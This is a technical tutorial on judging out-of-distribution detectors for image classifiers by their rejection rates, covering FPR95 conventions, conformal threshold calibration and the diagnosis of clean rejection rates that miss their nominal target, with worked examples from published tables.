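# Judging out-of-distribution detectors by their rejection rates on clean, corrupted and unrelated inputs

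## What a detector decides and what a rejection table reports

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data, so that the model can withhold an answer instead of guessing. Researchers have worked on it under that name since 2017, mostly with image classifiers. They often present results in a short table showing the share of inputs a detector rejects from the ordinary test set, from corrupted copies of it, and from one or two unrelated datasets.

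Classifiers need a detector because they cannot answer "none of these". A network with ten classes turns any image of the right size into ten probabilities that add up to one, even if the image belongs to none of the classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. The classifier should reject the selfies, but without a detector it will label each one as some dish. The probabilities offer only partial protection because, as *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) notes, deep networks tend to be highly confident on anomalous inputs too.

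### Score, threshold and two kinds of error

A detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a fixed threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, writes the score as S(x) and the threshold as λ, and rejects input x if S(x) ≥ λ and accepts it otherwise. A higher score here means a more foreign input. Many papers score in the opposite direction, and their scores can be converted to this convention by reversing the sign.

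Any classifier can provide the simplest score, which is the negative of its largest class probability. An image scores −0.99 if the classifier is 99% sure of its top class and −0.40 if it is 40% sure. The higher score means the image is more foreign. Other detectors measure how far an input's internal representation is from those of the training images, or use the probability a separate model assigns to the input. The rest of the procedure is the same for all of them.

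The detector can make two kinds of error. It can reject an in-distribution (ID) input, one from the same source as the training data, and discard an answer that was probably right. Or it can accept an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one from another source or of a class the model never learned, and pass on a meaningless answer without warning. Raising the threshold makes the first error rarer and the second more common. If ID and OOD scores overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors.

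The user therefore has to choose a nominal rate, α, which is the share of ID inputs the detector may reject, say 5%. To set the threshold, the user usually scores a calibration set, a batch of ID inputs held out only for this purpose, and places the threshold so that a share α of them scores above it. If fresh ID inputs resemble the calibration set, the detector should reject about α of them too. The false rejection rate is the share of clean ID test inputs the detector does reject, and the detection rate is the share of OOD inputs it rejects.

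### Which inputs count as foreign

"Different from the training data" can mean two things. Semantic shift is a change of class, where the input shows something the model has no label for. Covariate shift is a change of appearance that doesn't affect the correct label. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes and illustrates them with a vehicle's vision system. A bicycle is a semantic shift if the system has no concept of bicycles. Driving at night is a covariate shift, since the images look different though the categories may all be familiar. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the distribution of labels given an input unchanged.

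Most of the field counts only semantic shift as OOD. Zhang and colleagues state this convention explicitly. Under it, a blurry photograph of a dog is still in-distribution because the right answer is still "dog". But the appropriate convention depends on the application. The 2021 survey by Yang and colleagues also offers a broader definition, under which a detector should catch whatever the model "cannot or does not want to generalize" to. For high-risk uses such as medical image classification, they accept that a cautious designer may want the model to refuse anything that departs from its training data, including a familiar condition photographed in an unfamiliar way. Rejecting the same blurred image can therefore be correct in one evaluation and wrong in another, so evaluators need to specify which inputs should be rejected.

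OOD inputs are also divided into near-OOD, which closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD, which plainly do not. Genç et al. (2026) still use this distinction in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, but the line between the two is not settled. In *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) let near-OOD datasets differ from the training data only in class, while far-OOD datasets also looked obviously different. The second version kept a rule based on image content for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes are too varied for such a rule, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets by how well existing detectors did on them and called the harder ones near-OOD.

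### AUROC, FPR95 and the word "positive"

Most papers summarise a detector with one or both of two figures. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the detector scores a random OOD input as more foreign than a random ID input. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and one that ranks every OOD input above every ID input gets 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking and involves no threshold, so it does not measure whether a particular threshold is a good one.

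FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, requires a threshold. As the term is used here, the evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the ID test inputs, then measures the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. Lower is better. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way. An FPR95 of 20% means that the detector catches 80% of the OOD inputs while rejecting 5% of the ID ones.

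Other papers use the name FPR95 for a different quantity because they choose a different positive class. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) found the literature split on this choice. If ID inputs are the positive class, FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted, as above. If OOD inputs are positive, the evaluator sets the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD.

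The two can differ greatly. Suppose ID scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 2.

- To accept 95% of ID inputs, the threshold goes at 1.64, and the detector then accepts 25% of OOD inputs.
- To catch 95% of OOD inputs, it has to come down to −0.29, and the detector then rejects 61% of ID inputs.

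Both numbers are "the FPR95" of the same detector. Its AUROC is 0.91 whichever class is labeled positive, as long as reversing the labels also reverses the direction of the score.

Papers differ on whether OOD or ID is the positive class, so their FPR95 figures may not be comparable. Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their FPR95 of 34.9% for the largest-probability score on CIFAR-10 means that the detector flags about a third of ordinary CIFAR-10 images when it catches 95% of the OOD images. *OpenOOD* treated ID as positive in its first version and switched to OOD in its second. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, calls OOD positive but defines FPR95 at the point where 95% of the ID data is correctly classified, which is the convention for treating ID as positive. It is safest to ignore the word "positive" and check which group the 95% applies to.

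A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs depends only on the ID data, whereas one that catches 95% of OOD inputs has to be reset for each new OOD dataset. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to resetting the threshold, because a deployed detector has only one and nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs it will receive.

A rejection table meets that objection, at least when its author fixes the threshold before testing and applies it unchanged to every test set. It also reports the measured false rejection rate on ID test inputs, which can miss its target. FPR95 cannot show such a miss, because the evaluator adjusts the threshold until exactly 5% of those inputs are rejected.

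### Two published tables

Two tables, from 2020 and 2019, serve as worked examples from here on because they are small and their source papers explain how the thresholds were set. They are not a guide to how well detection works today, which depends heavily on the test set. For example, with a single strong ImageNet classifier and the best of 21 detectors for each dataset, Rozumnyi and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 1.2% on photographs of plants and 65.0% on their own collection of 655 images, which they found among the mislabelled pictures in ImageNet's validation set.

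#### Table A: SDIM-logit

*Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier* (Wang, 2020) builds a detector called SDIM-logit on top of an already trained image classifier. SDIM-logit modifies SDIM, which Wang and Yiu (2020) had trained from scratch in *Classification with Rejection*.

SDIM-logit leaves the original classifier frozen and works on its logits, the raw class scores a network produces before converting them to probabilities. A small additional network, with about 12,000 parameters compared with the base model's 21 million, maps the logits to a new representation in which each class has its own Gaussian distribution. Training raises the likelihood of an image under its true class and lowers it under the others.

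The system finds the class under which a new image is most likely and rejects the image if its log-likelihood under that class is below the class's threshold. Here low values indicate foreign images, so to match the convention above, we can define the score as the class threshold minus the log-likelihood and reject the image when the score is greater than zero.

Wang set the thresholds from the training images, without a separate calibration set. For each class, he ranked the images that the model classified correctly by log-likelihood and put the threshold at the 1st percentile. About 1% of these images fall below it, so the nominal rate is 1%. He also tried the 2nd percentile.

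The model had learned CIFAR-10, whose test set has 10,000 images. The corrupted images come from CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 pictures at five levels of severity. The foreign dataset is SVHN, colour photographs of house numbers at the same 32 × 32 pixel size, which *OpenOOD v1.5* lists as far-OOD for CIFAR-10. These are the results for the larger of Wang's two base classifiers, a ResNeXt-29, at the 1st percentile:

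| Test set | Rejected | Accuracy with no rejection | Accuracy on accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 4.19% | 95.24% | 97.76% |
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 1 | 29.87% | 87.60% | 97.85% |
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 2 | 40.32% | 80.79% | 96.58% |
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 3 | 48.80% | 73.96% | 95.43% |
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 4 | 57.05% | 65.97% | 92.70% |
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | 67.56% | 54.10% | 84.67% |
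| SVHN | 98.54% | – | – |

SVHN has no accuracy figures because no CIFAR-10 label is right for a house number. Rejection rates followed a similar pattern with the smaller base classifier, a ResNet-18: 4.10% on clean images, 23.47% rising to 59.08% on corrupted ones, and 98.40% on SVHN. Moving the ResNeXt thresholds to the 2nd percentile raised the rejection rate to 5.85% on clean images and 98.77% on SVHN.

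#### Table B: the typicality test

The second detector uses a generative model, which learns how probable each image is. Earlier work had shown that such a model, when trained on CIFAR-10, can assign higher likelihood to SVHN house numbers than to its own training images, so a detector that rejects only low-likelihood images would accept the house numbers. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) aims to fix this problem.

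Nalisnick and colleagues base their explanation on where samples fall in high-dimensional space. The density of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution is highest at its centre, but with thousands of dimensions almost none of the volume is there. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, and nearly every random draw in that many dimensions lands about √3,072, or 55, standard deviations from the centre. A point at the centre would be a very unusual draw despite having the highest density. They conclude that a detector should test whether an input's likelihood is typical, and reject values that are too high as well as those that are too low.

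The test judges a batch of M inputs together. Its score is

> | average of −log p(x) over the batch − average of −log p(x) over the training set |

where p(x) is the likelihood the model gives to image x. The bars mean that only the size of the gap counts and not its direction. Averaging over more inputs reduces chance variation, so larger batches make smaller gaps detectable. The price is that the detector accepts or rejects all M inputs as a block. The rates in this table are shares of batches, which makes them a different unit from the single images in Table A.

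Nalisnick and colleagues set the threshold using 5,000 images from the ID test split. They drew 50 bootstrap batches of size M from these images, sampling with replacement, and computed the score of each batch. The threshold is the 0.99 quantile of the 50 scores, which is close to the largest of them. The nominal rate is therefore 1%, or α = 0.01 in the notation used here, though they write α = 0.99 for the quantile. They then split another 5,000 test images into batches (500 batches when M is 10) and recorded the share rejected. They repeated the procedure ten times with different random splits and report the mean and standard deviation.

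The training data for the greyscale experiments was FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing). The foreign datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits) and NotMNIST (letters in many typefaces). The main example is a PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image one pixel at a time. The table adds two other kinds of generative model, Glow and a variational autoencoder (VAE), for comparison. The ± figures are standard deviations in percentage points.

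| Model | M | FashionMNIST, clean | MNIST | NotMNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PixelCNN | 2 | 3% ± 1 | 56% ± 13 | 1% ± 0 |
| PixelCNN | 10 | 4% ± 2 | 100% ± 0 | 1% ± 1 |
| PixelCNN | 25 | 5% ± 3 | 100% ± 0 | 1% ± 1 |
| Glow | 10 | 2% ± 2 | 100% ± 0 | 69% ± 11 |
| VAE | 10 | 4% ± 2 | 94% ± 2 | 100% ± 0 |

### The inference such tables invite

Concluding that a detector works because it rejects 4.19% of ordinary inputs and 98.54% of foreign ones leaves three questions unanswered. Readers will probably still draw that conclusion, which is a natural one, and the first two PixelCNN figures at M = 10, 4% and 100%, seem to support it even more strongly.

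Both detectors rejected about 4% of clean inputs, although their nominal rate was 1%. Either something went wrong between setting the threshold and testing it, or there is some reason to expect a higher rate.

The table does not settle whether a high rejection rate on corrupted images is good. Wang counts these images, along with images of unknown classes, among the "illegal inputs" that a classifier should reject, and on that view a rejection rate of 67.56% is better than one of 29.87%. Zhang and colleagues would count the same corrupted images as in-distribution, so each rejection could be a mistake.

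A detector that rejects one unrelated dataset may accept another. The PixelCNN test rejected every batch of digits but only 1% of the batches of letters from NotMNIST, with the same model and the same way of setting the threshold. If Nalisnick and colleagues had left out the NotMNIST column, the remaining two would have looked like a nearly perfect result.

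## Setting the threshold and predicting rejection on clean inputs

An evaluator needs to know how far chance alone can move the clean rate from α to judge whether rates of about 4%, like those in the two tables, indicate a fault. If the threshold is set on held-out ID inputs, this can be calculated exactly, and the result is the same for any model and any score without ties.

### Rejection as a hypothesis test

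A detector in effect runs a hypothesis test on every input. The null hypothesis is that the input is ID, and the detector rejects an input whose score would be surprising if that were true. A false rejection is a type I error, and a missed OOD input is a type II error. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that only the type I error rate can be guaranteed. It can be measured on ID inputs, but guaranteeing a detection rate requires knowing something about future OOD inputs.

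The usual measure of surprise is the p-value, which here means the probability that an ID input would score at least as high as the input in question. An exact p-value would require the full distribution of ID scores, which nobody has. A conformal p-value replaces it with a count over the calibration set. The name comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that attaches error guarantees to a model's outputs by comparing new inputs with held-out ones. The procedure has four steps:

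1. Hold out n ID inputs that play no part in training the model or designing the score.
2. Compute the score of each.
3. For a new input x with score s(x), compute p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least s(x)) / (n + 1).
4. Reject x if p(x) is at most α.

With n = 1,000 calibration inputs and α = 5%, suppose 12 of them score at least as high as x. Then p(x) is 13/1,001, or 1.3%, and the detector rejects x. If 80 score at least as high, p(x) is 81/1,001, or 8.1%, and the detector accepts x.

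In practice the detector can compare s(x) with a fixed threshold instead of counting calibration scores for each new input. At these settings p(x) is at most 5% when no more than 49 calibration scores reach s(x), that is, when s(x) is above the 50th-highest calibration score, so that score is the threshold. In general the threshold is the l-th highest calibration score, where l is α(n + 1) rounded down.

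An OOD input can have an ordinary score, so a large p-value is not evidence that an input is ID, as Magesh and colleagues note. The share of rejections that are mistakes depends on how common OOD inputs are as well as on α, so α should not be read as that share.

The "+1" in the formula counts the new input itself, which under the null hypothesis is another ID input. Many detectors leave it out. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021), for example, sets the threshold directly from the share of held-out clean inputs that would be rejected. With 1,000 calibration inputs, leaving out the correction has little effect. It moves the threshold from the 50th-highest score to the 51st and raises the average false rejection rate from 5.0% to 5.1%. With 20 inputs, it moves the threshold from the highest score to the second-highest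 and raises the average rate from 4.8% to 9.5%.

The correction also shows when a calibration set is too small. With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a test at 5% needs at least 19 inputs to reject anything, and a test at 1% needs at least 99.

### Why the average rate is at most α

The guarantee requires only that the calibration inputs and the new ID input be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, list two common ways to get this: drawing all the inputs independently from the same distribution, or drawing them at random without replacement from one finite pool, as an evaluator does when shuffling a dataset and splitting it into a calibration set and a test set.

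Vovk (2012) calls the result "almost obvious" in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and the proof is short. Suppose first that no two scores are equal.

1. The score function was fixed beforehand, so the n calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable too. Every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely, and the new score therefore has probability 1/(n + 1) of being the highest, the same probability of being the second-highest, and so on down.
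2. If the new score is the k-th highest of the n + 1, then k − 1 calibration scores are above it, and its p-value is k/(n + 1).
3. The detector rejects when k/(n + 1) ≤ α, which happens for k = 1, 2, …, l. The probability of rejection is therefore l/(n + 1).
4. Rounding α(n + 1) down to l removes less than 1, so l/(n + 1) is at most α and falls short of it by less than 1/(n + 1).

For n = 1,000 and α = 5% the probability is 50/1,001, or 4.995%.

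Ties can only lower the rejection rate. Breaking each tie at random brings back the case just proved. The conformal p-value counts every tied calibration score against rejection, so it is never smaller than the p-value with ties broken, and the detector never rejects more often. It may reject much less often. For example, if a coarse score gives its top value to 10% of ID inputs, a test at 5% will almost never reject anything.

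The proof breaks down if the calibration inputs helped to shape the detector, because the detector may then score them differently from fresh ones.

It also holds only on average over all ID inputs. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate that errs on 10% of men and no women. A detector can similarly reject 5% of ID images overall but 20% of one class. To fix this, both Vovk and Angelopoulos et al. describe calibrating each group separately. A detector's groups can be the classes that the model predicts, since these are known for every input. The same proof then holds within each group. The drawback is that each threshold is based on only a fraction of the calibration set.

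### What one calibration set can do to the rate

The proof also averages over calibration sets, but an evaluator has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that buys an expensive set of clean examples and builds an outlier detector on it. The guarantee holds on average across many companies with different datasets, but not necessarily for this one. If its calibration inputs happen to have unusually low outlier scores, its threshold will be too low, and the detector will reject too many ID inputs for as long as that threshold stays in use.

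The realised rate is the share of all ID inputs that score above one particular threshold. Its distribution follows from a change of scale. Replace each calibration score by the share of all ID inputs that score higher. If the scores are continuous and the inputs independent, these shares are n independent draws from the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. The threshold is the l-th highest score, so the realised rate is the l-th smallest of n uniform draws. That quantity has a well-known distribution:

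> realised false rejection rate ~ Beta(l, n + 1 − l)

For n = 1,000 and α = 5%, the realised rejection rate follows a Beta(50, 951) distribution, with a mean of 5.0% and a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets give a rate between 3.7% and 6.4%. Nearly half give a rate above 5%, which is consistent with the guarantee because it covers only the average across calibration sets.

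In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked the formula on the more than 530,000 extra photographs in SVHN, a house-number dataset. They divided these into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. For each set, they computed a threshold at α = 10% and measured the rejection rate on the more than 520,000 images outside it. The 53 rates scattered around 10%, and a Beta distribution fitted to them had parameters very close to the predicted ones. Because all the images came from one pool, the experiment confirms the formula where its assumptions hold, but doesn't show that they hold in any particular deployment.

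The spread depends on how many calibration inputs lie beyond the threshold, which is roughly αn. Bates and colleagues note that the standard deviation, as a fraction of the rate, shrinks approximately as 1/√(αn). Smaller nominal rates therefore need more calibration inputs for the same relative precision. With 1,000 inputs, the standard deviation is about 14% of a 5% rate but 31% of a 1% rate, and reducing the 31% to 14% takes about 5,000 inputs. Even with 1,600 inputs, a detector set at 1% has about a 3% chance of a realised rate above 1.5%.

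### The range for an observed clean rate

The evaluator can only estimate the realised rate from a finite test set. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) separates two sources of chance in this estimate. The finite calibration set makes the threshold vary, and the finite test set adds sampling error. Given the realised rate, the number of rejections in the test set follows a binomial distribution. The realised rate itself follows a Beta distribution, so the number of rejections over random draws of both sets follows a beta-binomial distribution.

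The variances add up. With n = 1,000 and 10,000 clean test inputs:

- the calibration set contributes a standard deviation of 0.69 points;
- the test set contributes about √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or 0.22 points;
- together they come to √(0.69² + 0.22²), or about 0.72 points.

A clean rejection rate between about 3.7% and 6.5% is then unremarkable, since 95% of correctly run evaluations would land in that range. Adding more test inputs would barely narrow the range, because nearly all of the spread comes from the calibration set. When the test set is small, most of the spread comes from the test set instead, a case that *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) also warns about. With only 200 test inputs, the standard deviation rises to 1.7 percentage points, and a clean rate of 8% would not be unusual.

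The Beta formula for the realised rate needs independent inputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that exchangeability alone does not guarantee the formula. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) proves the beta-binomial formula for the observed rate from exchangeability, a weaker assumption than independence. Evaluators can get exchangeability by shuffling, even when the pool itself is not a set of independent draws.

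Chance does not explain the 4.19% rejection rate in Table A. Wang set the thresholds on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and tested on 10,000 images. If the training and test images were exchangeable, the standard deviation around the nominal 1% would be about 0.1 percentage points by these formulas. The observed rate is about thirty standard deviations above 1%.

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) report a good result in *The Signal in the Noise*. Their detector maps each image back to the random noise from which a generative model would have produced it, and rejects the image if the noise looks atypical. The score is the larger of two statistics, each converted to a rank among the images in one half of a held-out calibration set. They use the other half to set the threshold. On the CIFAR-10 test set, they plotted the actual false rejection rate against the nominal one. The curve for the raw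 score was clearly off the diagonal, because the larger of two ranks is high more often than either rank alone, but after calibration the curve lay close to it.

The paper's written guarantee is far weaker than its plot suggests. For 5,000 calibration images split in half and α = 5%, the guaranteed upper bound on the clean rejection rate is about 20%, with 95% confidence. The Beta formula lowers this bound to about 5.7% at the same confidence, provided no scores tie. It applies because the first half of the images only helps to define the score, so the other 2,500 can serve as an ordinary calibration set.

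### A threshold that holds with 95% confidence

Some users can't accept an even chance of exceeding the nominal rate. A clinic with staff to review 5% of its scans may need to know that the detector will not send it 6%. Raising the threshold a little keeps the realised rate under 5% for nearly all calibration sets, not just on average.

How much to raise it follows from another count. Consider the 5% of all ID inputs with the highest scores. The realised rate exceeds 5% exactly when the threshold falls below that group, and this happens when fewer than l of the calibration inputs belong to it. The number that do belong to it is binomial, with n trials and probability 5%. For 95% confidence the user therefore picks the largest l that satisfies

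> P(Binomial(n, 0.05) ≤ l − 1) ≤ 0.05

Vovk proves that this condition is exact for continuous scores. With n = 1,000, l = 39 gives a probability of 4.3% and l = 40 gives 6.0%, so the correct choice is l = 39. This raises the threshold from the 50th-highest calibration score to the 39th-highest. The detector now rejects inputs with p-values of at most 39/1,001, or 3.9%, instead of 5%, and its realised rejection rate is below 5% with 95.7% confidence.

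*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) turns the same idea into an algorithm that searches for the cut-off by bisection. At each step, it computes the rate that a draw from the Beta distribution exceeds with probability δ, the risk of failure the user will tolerate. The paper's examples use δ = 10%, which allows l = 41 with 1,000 calibration inputs.

The table below gives the results for three sizes of calibration set at α = 5%. The observed rates assume 10,000 clean test inputs.

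| Calibration inputs | Ordinary threshold | Standard deviation of realised rate | 95% range for observed rate | Threshold for 95% confidence | Average rate at that threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5th-highest score | 2.1 points | 1.6% to 10.0% | 2nd-highest score | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 50th-highest score | 0.69 points | 3.7% to 6.5% | 39th-highest score | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | 500th-highest score | 0.22 points | 4.4% to 5.6% | 464th-highest score | 4.6% |

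The extra confidence reduces the detection rate, but only slightly if the calibration set is large. In the previous section's example with normally distributed scores, lowering the false rejection rate from 5% to 3.9% lowers the detection rate from 75% to 73%.

The exact calculation is worth doing. Vovk also gives a simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value. For 1,000 inputs, this formula would put the threshold at the 11th-highest score, with an average false rejection rate of 1.1% and a detection rate of 64% in the same example. Detection falls by another nine percentage points, and the formula's only advantage is that it is shorter.

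All this assumes that the user fixes α before looking at the results. A user who tries several values and keeps the most attractive one needs a bound that holds for all of them at once. Bates and colleagues construct p-values with this property, but the adjustment is larger. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, an ordinary p-value of 2.5% becomes about 3.8%.

### Why zero is the wrong target

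A correctly calibrated test with a nominal rate of 1% will reject about 1% of clean batches however good the score is, because the threshold sits where 1% of ID scores exceed it. If the rate is zero over a large test set, the threshold is too high for the nominal rate. Nalisnick and colleagues write of their clean column that "ideally this number should be 0.00", although they set every test in the table at a nominal rate of 1%.

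Setting the threshold too high lowers the detection rate. In the normal example, a user who asks for a 5% rejection rate on clean inputs and gets 1% detects 63% of OOD inputs instead of 75%. At 0.1%, the user detects 48%. A rejection rate of exactly zero would require an infinitely high threshold, which would detect nothing.

One of the baselines in the same paper behaves this way. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two samples, checks whether the likelihoods in a batch look like those of the training set. On pairs of inputs, it scored the ideal 0.00 on clean data for all six trained models, but it also scored 0.00 on every foreign dataset. It had rejected nothing, or almost nothing. A real 1% test would have rejected about 25 of the 2,500 clean FashionMNIST pairs, so the zeros were a warning sign rather than a perfect result.

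A clean rate above α distorts comparisons in the opposite direction. With the PixelCNN and pairs of images, the typicality test rejected 56% of MNIST pairs, while Student's t-test, another baseline, rejected 23%. But the typicality test also rejected 3% of clean pairs and the t-test 1%, although both had the same nominal rate. Some of the typicality test's lead may come from rejecting more pairs of every kind. The size of this effect can't be determined from the table, which doesn't give both detection rates at the same clean rate.

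The clean rate should therefore be α, within the range that chance allows. A user who finds a 1% rate too high should choose a smaller α and recalibrate, which shows how many detections are lost. The only good reason for a clean rate somewhat below α is a deliberately cautious threshold, such as the one at the 39th-highest score, and the expected rate is then 3.9%, not zero.

### What FPR95 cannot check

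FPR95, as defined here, sets its threshold on the ID test inputs, so the detector rejects 5% of them by construction. It therefore doesn't show whether the detector would also reject 5% of ID inputs that weren't used to set the threshold.

Suppose a detector's scores are generally higher on test images than on calibration images, so a threshold set to reject 5% of calibration images rejects 12% of test images. A rejection table with a frozen threshold would show the 12%, whereas FPR95 would be computed at a higher threshold that the user could not have found in advance.

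Reehorst and Schniter report detection rates "at a false-alarm rate of 5%" in the same paper that presents their high-confidence threshold, such as 99.3% on SVHN and 54.3% on CIFAR-100 for a detector trained on CIFAR-10. They chose the threshold for these figures by measuring the false-alarm rate on the test set itself. The figures allow a fair comparison of scores because every detector has the same false-alarm rate, but they don't test the guarantee, which applies to thresholds set from separate validation data.

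The other version of FPR95, in which the evaluator sets the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs, does measure the false rejection rate. Novello and colleagues use it, but note that estimating it from a finite sample can make the detector look better than it is. They propose a corrected version that errs on the pessimistic side with high probability. This version doesn't test calibration either, because the threshold comes from the OOD test data and there is no nominal rate to compare the result with.

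Checking a threshold requires ID inputs that weren't used to set it. Bomatter and colleagues set aside 10% of CIFAR-10's training images before training and keep the whole test set for testing. Nalisnick and colleagues instead split the test set into two sets of 5,000. With that split, a rejection rate of about 4.2% to 5.9% on clean inputs would be unremarkable for a detector that judges single images at α = 5%.

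## Finding out why the clean rejection rate is off

A clean rejection rate needs an explanation if it falls outside the range expected by chance, given α and the sizes of the calibration and test sets. The usual causes are a threshold set on training data, clean test inputs from a different source than the calibration inputs, several detectors combined into one, and inputs that depend on each other.

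Before looking for a fault, the evaluator should check that the range was computed from enough calibration scores. The typicality test in Table B rejected 4% of clean PixelCNN batches at M = 10, against a nominal rate of 1%. Training data did not cause the excess, because Nalisnick and colleagues used held-out validation images to avoid the effect of the model overfitting its training set. But they set each threshold from only 50 bootstrap scores, and a 1% test needs at least 99. A threshold at the highest of 50 scores gives an average clean rejection rate of 1/51, or 2.0%, and one at the second-highest gives 3.9%. The 0.99 quantile lies at or between these two scores, so 4% is close to what the procedure would produce whichever detection score it used. Thousands of bootstrap batches would have taken little extra computation, since the likelihoods were already computed.

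If the range is right and the rate is still outside it, a quick way to narrow down the cause is to pool the calibration scores with the clean test scores, shuffle them, split them again at the original sizes, and reset the threshold. The clean rejection rate, averaged over a hundred repeats, should be very close to α because shuffling makes the two parts exchangeable.

- If the average is close to α but the original split was far from it, the two sets differ. Either the threshold came from training data or the inputs came from different sources.
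- If the shuffled rate is also wrong, the fault is in the decision rule, and the evaluator should look for several detectors joined together.
- If the original rate was only a little outside the range, the range may be too narrow because the inputs are not independent.

### A threshold set on training data

Table A's 4.19% amounts to 419 rejections among 10,000 images, where the nominal 1% would give about 100, and chance can't explain the difference.

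Wang set the thresholds on training images that the model classified correctly. Training had raised the likelihood of these images under their true classes, so they get lower out-of-distribution scores than new images. As a result, more than 1% of clean new images exceed a threshold that only 1% of these training images exceed. Leaving out the misclassified images lowers the threshold further, because they tend to have low likelihoods and would have supplied some of the highest scores.

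The published accuracies make it possible to separate the two effects. With the ResNeXt, 95.24% of all test images and 97.76% of the accepted ones were classified correctly, which fixes how many of the 419 rejected images the model had got wrong. The same arithmetic works for the ResNet-18:

| Base classifier | Correctly classified images rejected | Misclassified images rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
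| ResNeXt-29 | 158 of 9,524 (1.7%) | 261 of 476 (55%) | 419 |
| ResNet-18 | 329 of 9,501 (3.5%) | 81 of 499 (16%) | 410 |

Of the correctly classified training images, 1% fell beyond the thresholds, so any rejection rate above 1% in the correctly classified column comes from the difference between training and test images. The two networks have almost the same total number of extra rejections, but this difference accounts for about 60 of them with the ResNeXt and about 230 with the ResNet-18. Nearly all the others are misclassified images, and the data used to set the thresholds contained none of those.

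The filter may have removed few images, because networks of this kind usually classify nearly all of CIFAR-10's training images correctly. In that case the shortage of errors also results from the network having been fitted to those images. A user may be glad that the detector rejects 261 wrong answers, but the rejection rate is still four times the one the user asked for.

Misclassified ID images often score as OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) compared several detectors with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, and all of them separated OOD images much better from correctly classified ID images than from misclassified ones. A calibration set therefore needs to include misclassified images at the rate they normally occur.

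The fix is to hold out some images before any training begins, and to include the misclassified ones when measuring the rejection rate. For SDIM-logit, neither the base classifier nor the small network on top should be trained on the held-out images, because the score depends on both. If training is already over, the evaluator can split the test set instead.

In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) measured clean rejection rates across 96 combinations of model and dataset, covering images, text and documents. Thresholds meant to reject 10% of clean inputs rejected 19.4% of clean test inputs on average when set on training data, and 10.0% when set on held-out test inputs. Balachandran attributes the gap to drift between training and test data, and says that a real deployment has only training data. The second claim is too pessimistic, since a developer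 can usually set some data aside before training.

Setting the threshold from training scores distorts the clean rejection rate less when the model is simple. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to normal data and set thresholds from the tail of the training scores. With a 1% target, the detector rejected between 0.96% and 1.14% of held-out data on four datasets with few variables. The rate rose above the target on the datasets with the most variables.

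*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), which looks for hidden computing jobs in power-grid measurements, had a more drastic failure. The project first set its thresholds on the same 39 hours of data it then used for scoring. On 202 new hours, three detectors raised false alarms in 118, 121 and 41 hours, and the project withdrew the figures based on them.

### Calibration and test inputs from different sources

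Even held-out calibration data can differ from the clean test data in source or preprocessing. A new season, hospital or camera can change the scores of ordinary inputs, and so can a different image-resizing routine. The evaluator can check for such changes by breaking the clean rejection rate down by date, site and device, and by running the same raw files through both the calibration and test preprocessing pipelines. If the source is the problem, the rate will be near α for inputs that match the calibration set and further from α for the others.

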